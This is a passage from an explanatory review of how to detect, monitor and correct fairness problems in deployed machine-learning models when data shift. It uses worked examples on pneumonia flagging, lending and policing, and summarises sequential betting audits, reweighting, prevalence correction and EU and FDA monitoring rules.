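| Rural patients | Number | With pneumonia before | With pneumonia after |
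|---|---|---|---|
| High fever (flagged) | 200 | 120 | 40 |
| No high fever (not flagged) | 800 | 80 | 160 |

The rural false-negative rate rises from 40% (80 of 200) to 80% (160 of 200). If the city's rate stays at 40%, the two rates now differ by 40 percentage points. The charts, predictions and explanations are exactly the same as before, so no test that uses only these can detect the change, however many patients it includes. The total number of pneumonia cases is also unchanged.

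An earlier paper by the same group, *Explanation Shift* (2022), gives a more general example in which two inputs swap their effects on the outcome. The overall distributions of the inputs and outcomes stay the same, and a developer can detect the change only by fitting a new model to the new outcomes and comparing its explanations with the old model's.

Checking a few outcomes would reveal the problem quickly. If the hospital followed up 30 flagged rural patients, it would find about 6 with pneumonia instead of 18.

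### Alarms for harmful shifts only

Some methods try to ignore harmless shifts by predicting where the model will fail. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model on source data to predict the first one's errors. It proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a cut-off on the second model's output that separates source cases with large errors from the rest as well as possible.
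2. Count the share of new cases above the cut-off as they arrive.
3. Raise an alarm when that share clearly exceeds the source rate of large errors plus a chosen tolerance. The calculation allows for the fact that the developer checks repeatedly.

The second model can be crude. In tests on four datasets, it explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but picked out 40% to 90% of the cases with large errors, and usually no more than a quarter of its picks were wrong. The researchers created the shifts by leaving certain people out of the training data and gradually bringing them back, which suits a method that looks for known weak spots. The limit on false alarms holds only if cases that wrongly look error-prone do not become more common.

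Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between models to detect harmful shifts. Their method, D3M, draws many slightly different versions of a network that all fit the source data. It raises an alarm if one of them disagrees with the main model on unusually many new patients. A model predicting hospital deaths hardly deteriorated in the years after training, and D3M raised few alarms compared with ordinary shift tests. When the team added older patients to the new data for a model trained on adults aged 18 to 52, the model's performance fell and D3M detected the change.

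D3M was less reliable on small samples. With 50 patients from a new hospital in a heart-disease dataset, it detected the harmful shift 69% of the time, with large differences between runs, while a classifier test detected it 98% of the time. On images of lymph-node tissue, D3M did better, with a detection rate of 99% compared with 59% for the classifier test.

Both methods work from the inputs, so neither would have raised an alarm in the fever example. They also don't compare groups automatically. A hospital could do this by counting error-prone or disputed cases separately for city and rural patients, but a second model trained mostly on city patients may predict rural errors poorly.

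### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

A developer who wants an estimate of the new error rate instead of an alarm can reweight labelled source cases until their inputs match the target inputs. In the earlier example of easy and hard charts, this would estimate a gap of 6 points between rural and city patients, because it accounts for the new mix of charts. It would miss the other 3 points of the true gap, which came from a higher error rate on hard charts.

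Another approach is to estimate the number of correct flags by adding up the model's scores for the flagged patients. If ten flagged patients each have a score of 0.8, about eight should have pneumonia. This requires the scores to stay calibrated in every group, and both outcome shifts and prevalence shifts can break calibration.

Other estimators make different assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) describes some that need the target's outcome rates and others that assume the inputs are independent of one another among people with the same outcome. The paper's own method allows the outcome rate and a few inputs to shift together. Asiaee and Aryan estimate each group's prevalence from unlabelled data, which works if the inputs of people with each outcome have the same distribution as before.

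A wrong assumption can make an estimate worse than no estimate. Leest and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. They simulated a real drop in users' listening and a database fault that recorded zero listening for half of all users. They estimated the model's F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) by reweighting, and compared the result with the estimate they would get by assuming that nothing had changed.

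| What happened | Average error of the reweighted estimate | Average error when assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Database fault | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.06 |

After the fault, many users with zero recorded listening were still active and unlikely to cancel, but reweighting treated them like the inactive users in the source data. Similarly, if a rural clinic's computer failed to send patients' earlier diagnoses, reweighting would treat those patients like people with no earlier diagnoses, and the wrong estimate would affect one group, the clinic's patients.

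Leest and colleagues suggest using the data system's logs to find such faults, then reproducing them on labelled source data. This generally gave better estimates than reweighting alone. In a 12-week illustration, a fault that affected many records had little effect on performance, so the size of a shift was a poor guide to its harm. The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled.

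Collecting a few true outcomes reduces the dependence on assumptions. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) describes a method that uses labelled records in each group to learn how outcomes relate to the model's scores and other recorded facts. The method then fills in the missing outcomes for that group's unlabelled records and averages the results to estimate fairness measures. The hospital should choose which patients to follow up at random, because patients who return on their own may be sicker. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also combines a few true outcomes with many predicted ones, and limits false alarms without assuming a particular kind of shift. This second method monitors a model's overall risk, not the gap between groups.

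### Flagging shifts that hurt a group

*DriftFair* (Hulcelle, Dong and colleagues, 2026) aims to retrain a model only when a shift threatens fairness. It uses a decision tree to find groups of people for whom the model is often wrong in the source data. A group is "unfairness-prone" if a sensitive attribute such as sex helps define it. A shift counts as harmful if the share of people in such groups rises, or a fairness measure worsens, by more than a set tolerance. The system then generates artificial training examples for the affected groups and retrains the model.

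The share of people in each region and demographic parity can both be calculated without outcomes, but the approach's other fairness measure, equality of true-positive rates, requires them. The approach also assumes covariate shift, so it does not flag a region where the model used to do well, even if the risks there have since changed.

The experiments give little evidence that the method is useful. Hulcelle and colleagues trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether a household owns or rents its home, then applied it to other states. They scored fairness between men and women by comparing true-positive rates, the share of actual owners the model identifies, with 1 meaning equal rates. The score was already 0.989 before retraining, which left little room for improvement, and it rose to 0.990. On the COMPAS data, retraining changed the fairness scores by 0.01 to 0.02, raising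 one and lowering two, and the scores varied by more than that between runs. In the census comparison with Florida, the region that triggered the alarm contained three people.

### When group membership is not recorded

Many hospitals and companies do not record the attributes they would need to compare groups. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest predicting missing attributes, such as ethnicity, from the images themselves. Other proxies include postcodes and names. Errors in a proxy usually make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose the model misses 40% of rural pneumonia patients and 20% of city ones, and the hospital guesses from postcodes who is rural. If 80% of the patients in each guessed group really belong there, the "rural" patients have a false-negative rate of

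0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%

and the "city" patients have a rate of 24%. The apparent gap is 12 points instead of 20. In general,

apparent gap = true gap × (v_r + v_c − 1)

where v_r and v_c are the shares of people guessed to be rural and urban who really are.

The proxy can also shift. If people move house and both shares fall to 70%, the apparent gap drops to 8 points, and the hospital may believe fairness has improved. The formula assumes the model does equally well on group members the proxy identifies correctly and those it gets wrong. If the model does worst on villagers in the most remote postcodes, who are the easiest to identify, the proxy can exaggerate the gap. A hospital can estimate these errors by asking a random sample of patients where they live, and should repeat the survey after a shift.

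Without a proxy, a developer can search for subgroups that nobody has named. The records that a classifier test most confidently labels "new" show which kinds of patient have become more common. The error-predicting model of Amoukou and colleagues can help identify patients for whom the main model is weak. A group found by both searches, such as people over 70 X-rayed on a portable machine, is worth following up, and clinic staff may recognise who these patients are. But these searches find only groups whose records look different. If seasonal migrants have the same charts as other patients but a higher risk of pneumonia, the hospital can discover that the model is failing them only by recording who is a migrant and waiting for outcomes.

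## How can fairness be monitored once outcomes arrive?

Once outcomes arrive, a hospital or bank can monitor fairness by comparing the model's error rates between groups. But small groups produce few outcomes, so confirming a serious gap can take months or years. The decisions people make with the model also affect which outcomes they see later, so the measured gap can be larger or smaller than the real one.

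### Writing the plan in advance

A monitoring plan, written before launch, sets out what staff will measure, for which groups and how often, and what they will do about a bad result. *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children* (Al Ghafri, Al Harthi and colleagues, 2026) presents such a plan for a tool in Oman, where the health ministry gives children with type 1 diabetes a sensor that tracks their blood sugar. Some children stop wearing it. The tool will predict which children will wear the sensor fewer than six days a week, so that nurses can offer them counselling. It will not affect who gets a sensor.

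| Part of the plan | Omani protocol |
|---|---|
| Measures | Mainly the false-negative rate, because a child the tool misses may go without counselling; also AUROC, specificity and calibration |
| Groups | Sex, age (10–13 and 14–18) and region; during the pilot, also insulin by injection or by pump |
| Baseline | Results for each group before launch; if false-negative rates differ by more than 10 points, the team sets separate thresholds and tests again |
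| Time window | Six months |
| Who reviews the results | An independent committee of a clinician, a biostatistician and a quality officer |
| Action | Pause the tool's outputs for the affected group, recalibrate the model, and ask the committee whether to resume |

The team will also keep a log of bias findings and publish it with the results. Any use after the pilot will require a further plan that covers drift, complaints and the conditions for withdrawing the tool.

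The protocol does not define the "meaningful" disparity that triggers a pause during the pilot, although the 10-point limit before launch is an obvious candidate. A pause could also do harm. If the tool misses too many girls, pausing it for girls could mean that even fewer of them are offered counselling, unless nurses offer it to all of them. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) leaves unresolved when a change in fairness should lead a hospital to pause a tool. The Omani plan has no results yet, since recruitment for the pilot was due to begin only in late 2026.

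A plan also needs a rule for late outcomes. If rural laboratories took two weeks longer than city ones to confirm pneumonia, the confirmed cases among last week's patients would come almost entirely from the city. The hospital should wait the same length of time for every patient and count only patients whose wait is over.

When monitoring raises an alarm, staff should check whether the model's use has changed before concluding that the model has deteriorated. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, a model flagged patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. Davis, Walsh and Matheny report that staff typically had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one true case during the first year, and 136 from February 2021. The hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader population, and the number was still only 22 among the kinds of patients covered from the start.

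### How many outcomes does it take?

Suppose a model misses 20% of cases in one group and 30% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a test at the 5% level, a hospital needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two false-negative rates. Here n is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290.

Only people who have the disease count towards the 290. If 2% of people have it, the hospital needs outcomes for about 14,500 people in each group. If the smaller group makes up a tenth of users, the system needs about 145,000 users to get enough cases from that group. The hospital can reduce this number by using all the cases from the larger group instead of an equal number from each. If the smaller group has the higher miss rate, the hospital then needs about 180 cases from that group, or 90,000 users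 in all.

The number of cases needed depends even more on the size of the gap between groups. Distinguishing a rate of 20% from one of 25% takes about 1,090 cases per group, while distinguishing 20% from 40% takes about 80.

The Omani pilot will include 150 children. Even if all of them wore their sensors too rarely, and half were girls, a test would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between girls and boys. Detecting gaps between 11 regions would be harder still. A six-monthly review that finds no disparity will therefore be weak evidence that there is none.

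Hospitals can pool their outcomes or use a longer time window, though a longer window delays detection of a problem. Davis, Walsh and Matheny suggest that small hospitals could monitor models together through the networks they already use to exchange records. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a test that adapts to the size of each group, which is useful for small overlapping groups such as elderly rural women. The test can show how uncertain a result is, but it can't make up for missing cases. Demographic parity is much easier to monitor because the calculation includes every patient, whether ill or not. If the model flags 20% of one group and 30% of another, 290 people per group are enough to detect the difference.

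### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A hospital that tests a fair model for bias every month at the 5% level, using only that month's patients, has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year. If each test instead uses all the data collected so far, the risk grows more slowly, because successive tests share most of their data. But a hospital that keeps testing for long enough will still eventually get a false alarm.

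One remedy is to make each test stricter than the last, for example by testing at 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on. This keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 5%, but by the tenth check the level is about 0.005%, and only a very large gap would raise an alarm. *Sequential* tests avoid this problem because their guarantee covers all the checks together, however many there are.

### Auditing by betting

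Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a sequential test based on an imaginary gambler who bets that the model is unfair. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and can profit in the long run only if the model really is unfair. To compare false-negative rates in the pneumonia example, the audit takes confirmed cases in pairs, one rural patient and one city patient:

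1. Before seeing the next pair, choose a stake λ between −½ and ½. A positive stake is a bet that the model misses rural patients more often.
2. Multiply the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ × (rural miss − city miss), where a miss counts as 1 and a detected case as 0.
3. If the wealth reaches 1/α, stop and conclude that the model is unfair. At the 5% level, α is 0.05 and the limit is 20.
4. Otherwise, adjust the stake in light of the results so far and continue.

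With a constant stake of 0.25, the first four pairs might go like this:

| Rural patient | City patient | Wealth is multiplied by | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Detected | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Detected | Detected | 1 | 1.25 |
| Missed | Detected | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Detected | Missed | 0.75 | 1.17 |

If the model is fair, gains and losses are equally likely, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1 whatever the stakes. By Ville's inequality, there is then at most a 1 in 20 chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20. The hospital can therefore check after every pair and stop whenever it likes.

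The test also ends sooner when the gap is large. If the model misses 30% of rural cases and 20% of city ones, the best stake is about 0.26, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 230 pairs on average. If the model misses 40% of rural cases instead, the average falls to about 70 pairs. The actual test takes longer because it has to estimate a good stake as it runs. Chugg and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average time it needs, and this limit more than quadruples when the gap halves.

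A hospital may want to ignore gaps smaller than some tolerance. To allow this, Chugg and colleagues run two games, one for each direction of the gap, and subtract the tolerance from the winnings in each. The hospital raises an alarm when its wealth in either game reaches 40. The time needed depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance, so with a tolerance of 5 points, a 10-point gap takes as long to confirm as a 5-point gap would with no tolerance.

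The test still works if the patients or the model change over time. It tests the hypothesis that the gap has been zero all along, and will eventually reject that hypothesis if a gap opens and stays open. It may miss a gap that soon closes.

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and health-insurance data. Repeating an ordinary test without correction sometimes gave false-alarm rates above 50%. Halving the significance level with each repeat controlled false alarms when the data were stable, but usually took longer than betting to detect real unfairness. When the team switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 steps, the corrected tests sometimes exceeded their permitted false-alarm rate, but betting did not.

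### Newer sequential tests

The betting test can show that a model is unfair but never that it is fair enough. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) proposes an audit that can reach either conclusion. After each new case, the audit compares how well the data fit the most plausible gap above the tolerance and the most plausible gap below it. It stops when one fits much better than the other or when the cases run out.

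When the true gap was close to the tolerance, these audits often ended without a verdict. Audits of true-positive rates needed more data than audits of demographic parity, for the reason given above. Seeing the model's scores as well as its decisions sometimes greatly reduced the data needed for demographic parity audits, but helped little when the gap was near the tolerance. A difference in average scores is also not the same as a difference in decisions. The method has a weaker guarantee than betting, because Pitsiorlas and colleagues chose practical stopping limits that do not fix the error rate exactly. They tested it on fixed datasets, not on a system in use.

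The monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) report an estimate of the fairness gap, with a margin of error, after every decision. One kind of margin holds at all times simultaneously, while a weaker kind holds only at each time separately. A hospital that watches the estimate continuously and acts when it looks bad needs the stronger kind. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), an overview of such methods, notes that a monitor can measure fairness over a finite run of decisions without assumptions about how the world changes, but not over an unlimited future.

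Equalized odds is a form of *conditional independence*. Earlier betting tests for this property assumed that the tester knew one of the relevant distributions exactly. *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting* (2026) presents a test designed to work when the tester has to estimate the distributions as the data arrive. This could help hospitals that want to test a model's scores without choosing a threshold.

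### What two monitoring tools compute

Commercial tools usually compare each period's result with a fixed limit. *Bias drift for models in production* describes the method used by Amazon Web Services (AWS). The user chooses a fairness measure, an allowed range and a time window, such as a demographic parity gap between −10 and 10 points over two days. The tool calculates a confidence interval for each window and raises an alert only if the whole interval lies outside the allowed range.

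This prevents many false alarms but makes the tool likely to miss real gaps in small groups. Suppose two days of data cover 50 people from each group, and the model flags 35% of one group and 20% of the other. The gap is 15 points, but its 95% interval runs from about −2 to 32 and overlaps the allowed range, so the tool raises no alert. The best estimate is outside that range, and the sample is too small to show whether the true gap is too, yet AWS interprets an overlap as a sign that the true gap is likely to be within the range. The documentation mentions no correction for repeated checks. Without one, a tool using 95% intervals would raise about four or five false alerts a year if the true gap were exactly 10 points.

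FairCanary, a research system (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022), compares two groups' whole distributions of scores. It ranks the people in each group by score and divides them into equal bins, such as tenths. In each bin, it subtracts one group's average score from the other's, so it compares the highest-scoring tenth of rural patients with the highest-scoring tenth of city patients. This can reveal differences that cancel out at the current threshold. To show which inputs contributed to a difference, FairCanary reuses the explanations that many monitoring systems already calculate for each prediction. It doesn't use outcomes, so it can't show whether the scores are right. Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated it only on synthetic data.

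### When decisions change the outcomes

A fairness test can give the wrong answer if the outcome data are misleading. A lender can check predictive parity by comparing the share of approved borrowers in each group who repay. But it can't count the rejected applicants who would have repaid, so it can't calculate any group's false-negative rate. This problem, called *selective labels*, also affects bail decisions, because only released defendants can fail to return to court.

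In medicine, a successful treatment can make a correct prediction look wrong. Suppose a model predicts which patients will need a ventilator. Without early treatment, 100 city patients and 100 rural patients would need one, and the model flags 80 in each group. City doctors treat the flagged patients at once, and half of them no longer need a ventilator. Rural patients get no early treatment.

| | City | Rural |
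|---|---|---|
| Flagged, needed a ventilator | 40 | 80 |
| Not flagged, needed a ventilator | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent false-negative rate | 33% | 20% |

The model is equally good for both groups, but it appears worse for city patients because they get better care. The Omani tool may face the same problem, since an alert will look like a false alarm if the child starts wearing the sensor after counselling. Records from Vanderbilt's model for predicting which patients will return to hospital are also hard to interpret. In the last year that Davis, Walsh and Matheny studied, fewer patients may have returned than the model predicted. The hospital could have become better at preventing returns, or the model could have become less accurate.

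A *feedback loop* arises when a model's decisions determine its next training data. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but police records show 11 offences in one and 9 in the other. A model sends the daily patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and officers record only the offences they see. Only the first district's total grows, so each retraining reinforces the model's mistake. The model's predictions will still appear correct to anyone who checks them against the same records.

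### How a fairness correction can repeat past prejudice

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, show that selective labels can make a fairness correction harm the group it should help. Suppose 100 city applicants and 100 rural applicants have equally good credit scores and would all repay a loan. In the past, the bank approved all of these city applicants but only half of the rural ones.

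| Applicants who would repay | High score | Medium score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| City, all applicants | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| City, past borrowers | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Rural, all applicants | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Rural, past borrowers | 40 | 10 | 0 |

If the bank now approved everyone with a medium or high score, it would accept 80% of reliable applicants in both groups. But its records cover only past borrowers, and among them this rule accepts 80 of 100 reliable city borrowers and all 50 reliable rural ones, so it seems to favour rural people. To equalize the rates at 80%, the bank raises the rural cut-off to a high score, which 40 of the 50 reliable rural borrowers have. Among all applicants, it now accepts 80% of reliable city people and 40% of reliable rural people, a 40-point gap that doesn't appear in the records.

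Kallus and Zhou call the unfairness that remains after such a correction *residual unfairness*. The identity for fairness gaps from the first section applies here, with past borrowers as the source and all applicants as the target. The correction makes the source gap zero, so the target gap equals the difference between the two groups' changes, (80 − 80) − (40 − 80) = 40 points. Selective labels cause no residual unfairness if the records distort both groups' rates equally. Residual unfairness arises when past decision-makers gave one group more benefit of the doubt than the other. Kallus and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions on the scores, the correction then disadvantages the group that was treated more harshly before.

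They illustrate this with New York's "stop, question and frisk" policy, under which police searched people they considered suspicious. They trained a model on records of stops to decide whom to search for weapons, then corrected it so that it targeted 11% of innocent people in every racial group. When they reweighted the records to represent the city's whole population, the share was still 11% for white people but 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people. These figures are better as an illustration than as a measurement, because they rely on the strong assumption that, within each precinct and racial group, people who were stopped resemble everyone else in all other recorded respects, including the reasons for suspicion.

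### Partial remedies

If a bank has kept all its applications, it can weight each past borrower by 1 divided by the chance of approval for someone with the same recorded facts. In the example, the bank approved a quarter of rural applicants with medium scores, so each of the 10 reliable borrowers among them counts as four. The rural records then represent 40 people with high scores and 40 with medium scores.

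The 20 reliable rural applicants with low scores are still missing, because no weight can represent people whom the bank never approved. To accept 80% of the reliable rural applicants in the weighted records, the bank would accept all those with high scores and 60% of those with medium scores. That would be 64% of all reliable rural applicants, so the true gap falls from 40 points to 16. The weights also assume that approval depended only on recorded facts, so they will be wrong if loan officers relied on an unrecorded interview.

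A bank can collect the missing outcomes by approving a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject, but it loses money when they default. A court can hardly release dangerous defendants at random. Where decision-makers differ in strictness, researchers can instead learn from the cases that only the more lenient ones approved. Kallus and Zhou cite a 2017 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues that does this with judges' bail decisions but does not examine whether the resulting rule is fair. For predictive policing, they cite a proposal by Ensign and colleagues to correct for how likely police were to observe a crime in each district.

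The betting test can also use such weights. In one experiment, Chugg and colleagues sampled people at different rates by region and reweighted the results. The test took longer but still controlled false alarms. The weighted test, too, requires everyone to have some chance of being observed.

A hospital should at least record which patients received treatment and when. It can also keep the results of the silent trial as a baseline, since the model's predictions could not have influenced care during that trial. Davis, Walsh and Matheny write that the field still needs methods that account for the effects of treatment.

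### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to monitor "high-risk" systems after release, but this duty does not yet apply in practice. High-risk systems include many medical devices and systems that score people's credit. Article 72 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Article 10 requires them to look for, prevent and correct biases in their data that could harm people's health or rights or lead to discrimination. If a system keeps learning in use, Article 15 requires its provider to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs.

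The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

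Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Lawmakers dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. The European Commission must instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

Article 4a of the new law already allows organisations to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if no other data would do and strict safeguards are in place. It covers organisations that use AI systems as well as those that develop them, but does not oblige them to look for bias. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first, which could make it difficult to follow the same groups for years.

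EU medical device law already requires manufacturers of medical AI to keep checking their devices after sale and, where appropriate, to collect further clinical evidence (Ardic and Dinc, 2026, *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*).

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most such software as medical devices. According to Ardic and Dinc, its guidance on planned updates expects manufacturers to monitor performance in real use and to define in advance when a decline should prompt action. Ardic and Dinc also list monitoring across patient subgroups among the expectations shared by the US, EU and UK. This is their summary of many documents, not a specific FDA limit on how far error rates may differ between groups.

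## How can a deployed model be corrected, and does correction restore fairness?

Developers can correct a deployed model by reweighting its training data, adjusting its scores or training it on new outcomes. These remedies often restore overall performance, but their effect on fairness is hard to predict. In a ten-year study of surgery on US veterans, updating the model narrowed some gaps between groups, widened others and left the rest unchanged.

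The choice of remedy depends on what has changed:

| What has changed | Remedy | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs or groups (covariate or demographic shift) | Reweight the source data and retrain | Target inputs, or the new group shares |
| How common the outcome is in each group (prevalence shift within groups) | Correct the scores and reset the thresholds | Target inputs and each person's group |
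| The risk that goes with an input (outcome shift) | Recalibrate, fine-tune or retrain | Target outcomes |
| The way equipment or software records the inputs | Repair the data | Knowledge of the fault |

Checking for faulty data first makes sense. Davis, Walsh and Matheny note that repairing an error introduced by a new data standard can restore performance without updating the model. In the Toronto kidney study, converting the image files helped far more than giving the model extra facts about the patients.

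### Reweighting old data

Importance weighting makes the source data resemble the target data. Each source record gets the weight

w = share of such cases in the target / share of such cases in the source

Suppose older patients make up 20% of cases in the training data but 50% in deployment. The developer gives each older patient's training record a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each younger patient's a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The developer then retrains the model, multiplying the loss on each record by its weight, so that errors on older patients count for more.

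Weighted data carry less information, because the result depends heavily on a few records. A standard measure of what remains is the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights). For 1,000 source records it is

1,000² / (200 × 2.5² + 800 × 0.625²) = 640

The 1,000 weighted records are therefore about as informative as 640 records drawn from the target population.

That loss is tolerable, but extreme weights cause a much larger one. If only 1% of source patients were older, their ten records would each have a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 40. One wrong diagnosis among the ten would count as much as 99 correct records of younger patients. A developer can cap the weights at, say, 10, but older patients would then make up 17% of the weighted data instead of 50%.

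The overall effective sample size can also hide a shortage in one group. Suppose the source data include 100 rural patients, of whom five are older, but half of the new rural patients are older. Weighting the 100 records to match the new patients reduces their effective sample size to 19. Developers should calculate the effective sample size for each group separately.

Reweighting the source data cannot help people who are missing from it altogether. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) warns that conventional methods would misclassify such a group, and proposes modeling the group explicitly.

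Correcting for demographic shift requires only one weight per group. If rural patients go from a tenth of arrivals to a third, each rural record gets a weight of 3.33 and each city record 0.74. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* applies such weights to test data to estimate how a model would behave under a new mix of groups, without retraining it.

Weighting by itself aims at accuracy in the new population, and a model can be accurate there and still unfair. Barrainkua and colleagues describe a method by Coston and colleagues that adds a fairness term. The model minimises

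weighted loss on source records + λ × fairness gap on target records

where λ sets the importance of fairness. The first term needs outcomes, which the source data have. The second can use target records without outcomes if the measure is demographic parity, because that depends only on the model's predictions and each person's group.

Small groups need particular attention during such adaptation. In *Domain Adaptation Targeting Heterogeneous and Imbalanced Subgroups*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) warn that treating the target population as uniform can increase unfairness when its subgroups differ in size.

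### Correcting scores when prevalence changes

Asiaee and Aryan, who proved that demographic parity rarely survives a prevalence shift within groups, also propose an algorithm to restore it. Their algorithm, TAP-GPPS, starts from a model with calibrated scores and needs target records with each person's group, but no target outcomes:

1. Estimate the new prevalence in each group.
2. Correct each person's score by Bayes' rule.
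3. For each of several possible acceptance rates, find the threshold in each group that produces that rate.
4. Choose the acceptance rate with the lowest estimated error.

The village outbreak shows how the first step can work without diagnoses. The pneumonia model flags 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of the others, and these rates stay the same under this kind of shift. If the model now flags 50% of rural patients, their prevalence must be

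(flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.50

Another way to estimate prevalence is to start with a guess, correct the scores to match it, use the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeat until the guesses barely change. The two methods gave nearly identical results in Asiaee and Aryan's experiments.

The estimate is less accurate when the sample is small or the model is weak. With 500 rural patients, random variation in the flagged share gives the estimate a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. For a weaker model whose true and false positive rates differ by only 20 points, the margin at the same sample size is about 22 points. In the experiments, the algorithm needed roughly 500 unlabelled people per group to bring the parity gap below 5 points.

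The second step uses two ratios, w₁ = new prevalence / old prevalence and w₀ = (1 − new prevalence) / (1 − old prevalence). A score s becomes

(w₁ × s) / [w₁ × s + w₀ × (1 − s)]

When prevalence rises from 0.3 to 0.5, w₁ is 1.67 and w₀ is 0.71. A score of 0.40 therefore becomes 0.667 / (0.667 + 0.429) = 0.61. A city patient who also scored 0.40 keeps that score, because prevalence in the city has not changed.

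To choose among acceptance rates, the algorithm estimates the error rate of each. Within a group, the error rate is prevalence × (1 − TPR) + (1 − prevalence) × FPR. The true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) at each threshold come from the source data, and the prevalence comes from the first step.

Asiaee and Aryan tested the algorithm on the resampled Adult data described earlier:

| New rates of high income in the two groups | Parity gap before | Parity gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
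|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 25% | 0.149 | 0.004 | 0.855 | 0.850 |
| 15% and 40% | 0.189 | 0.013 | 0.846 | 0.821 |
| 8% and 45% | 0.216 | 0.006 | – | 0.806 |

Parity cost half a point of accuracy when the two rates were close and 2.5 points when they were 25 points apart.

Most of the improvement in parity comes from resetting the thresholds. The score correction doesn't change the order of people within a group, so a developer can equalize acceptance rates without it. On synthetic data, resetting the thresholds alone cut the parity gap from 0.106 to 0.023, and the full algorithm cut it to 0.020. The corrected scores are still useful to a doctor who wants to know a patient's actual risk.

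In the same experiment, restoring parity raised the gap in equalized odds (here the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates) from 0.029 to about 0.15, and the gap in predictive parity from 0.144 to about 0.23. A hospital that wants equal error rates should therefore leave its decisions unchanged after such a shift, because equalized odds still holds and new thresholds would break it. Correcting the scores could also break it if the hospital kept a single cut-off of 0.5, since more rural patients would then exceed that cut-off.

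The algorithm also assumes that people with each outcome look the same as before. The alternative outbreak described earlier makes all rural patients sicker, so the model flags 60% of them although the true prevalence is 50%. The formula then gives a prevalence of (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.67, and a score of 0.40 becomes 0.76 instead of 0.61. Following up 100 randomly chosen rural patients would reveal the mistake, because about 50 would have pneumonia instead of the expected 67.

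### Recalibrating, fine-tuning and retraining

After an outcome shift, a developer needs new outcomes. The smallest change is *recalibration*, which keeps the model and adjusts its scores to match them. A common form is

log-odds of new score = a + b × log-odds of old score

where the log-odds of a score s are log[s/(1 − s)]. Changing only a, an intercept correction, raises or lowers every score. Changing b as well makes the scores more or less extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.10 becomes 0.25. Flexible recalibration fits a curve instead of a straight line.

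Recalibration can't add information that the old scores lack. In the earlier example of a virus that causes fever without pneumonia, 20% of rural patients had pneumonia after the shift, whether they had a fever (40 of 200) or not (160 of 800). If the model's score depends only on fever, recalibration can at best give every rural patient a 20% risk. The developer has to retrain the model with other inputs, such as blood oxygen.

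Fine-tuning continues training from the model's existing parameters, while full retraining starts from scratch. Fine-tuning can change only a small fraction of the parameters. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* presents a method that changes 0.016% of the parameters of TabPFN-3, a large pretrained model for tables. The method raised average worst-group accuracy across five benchmarks without needing to know anyone's group.

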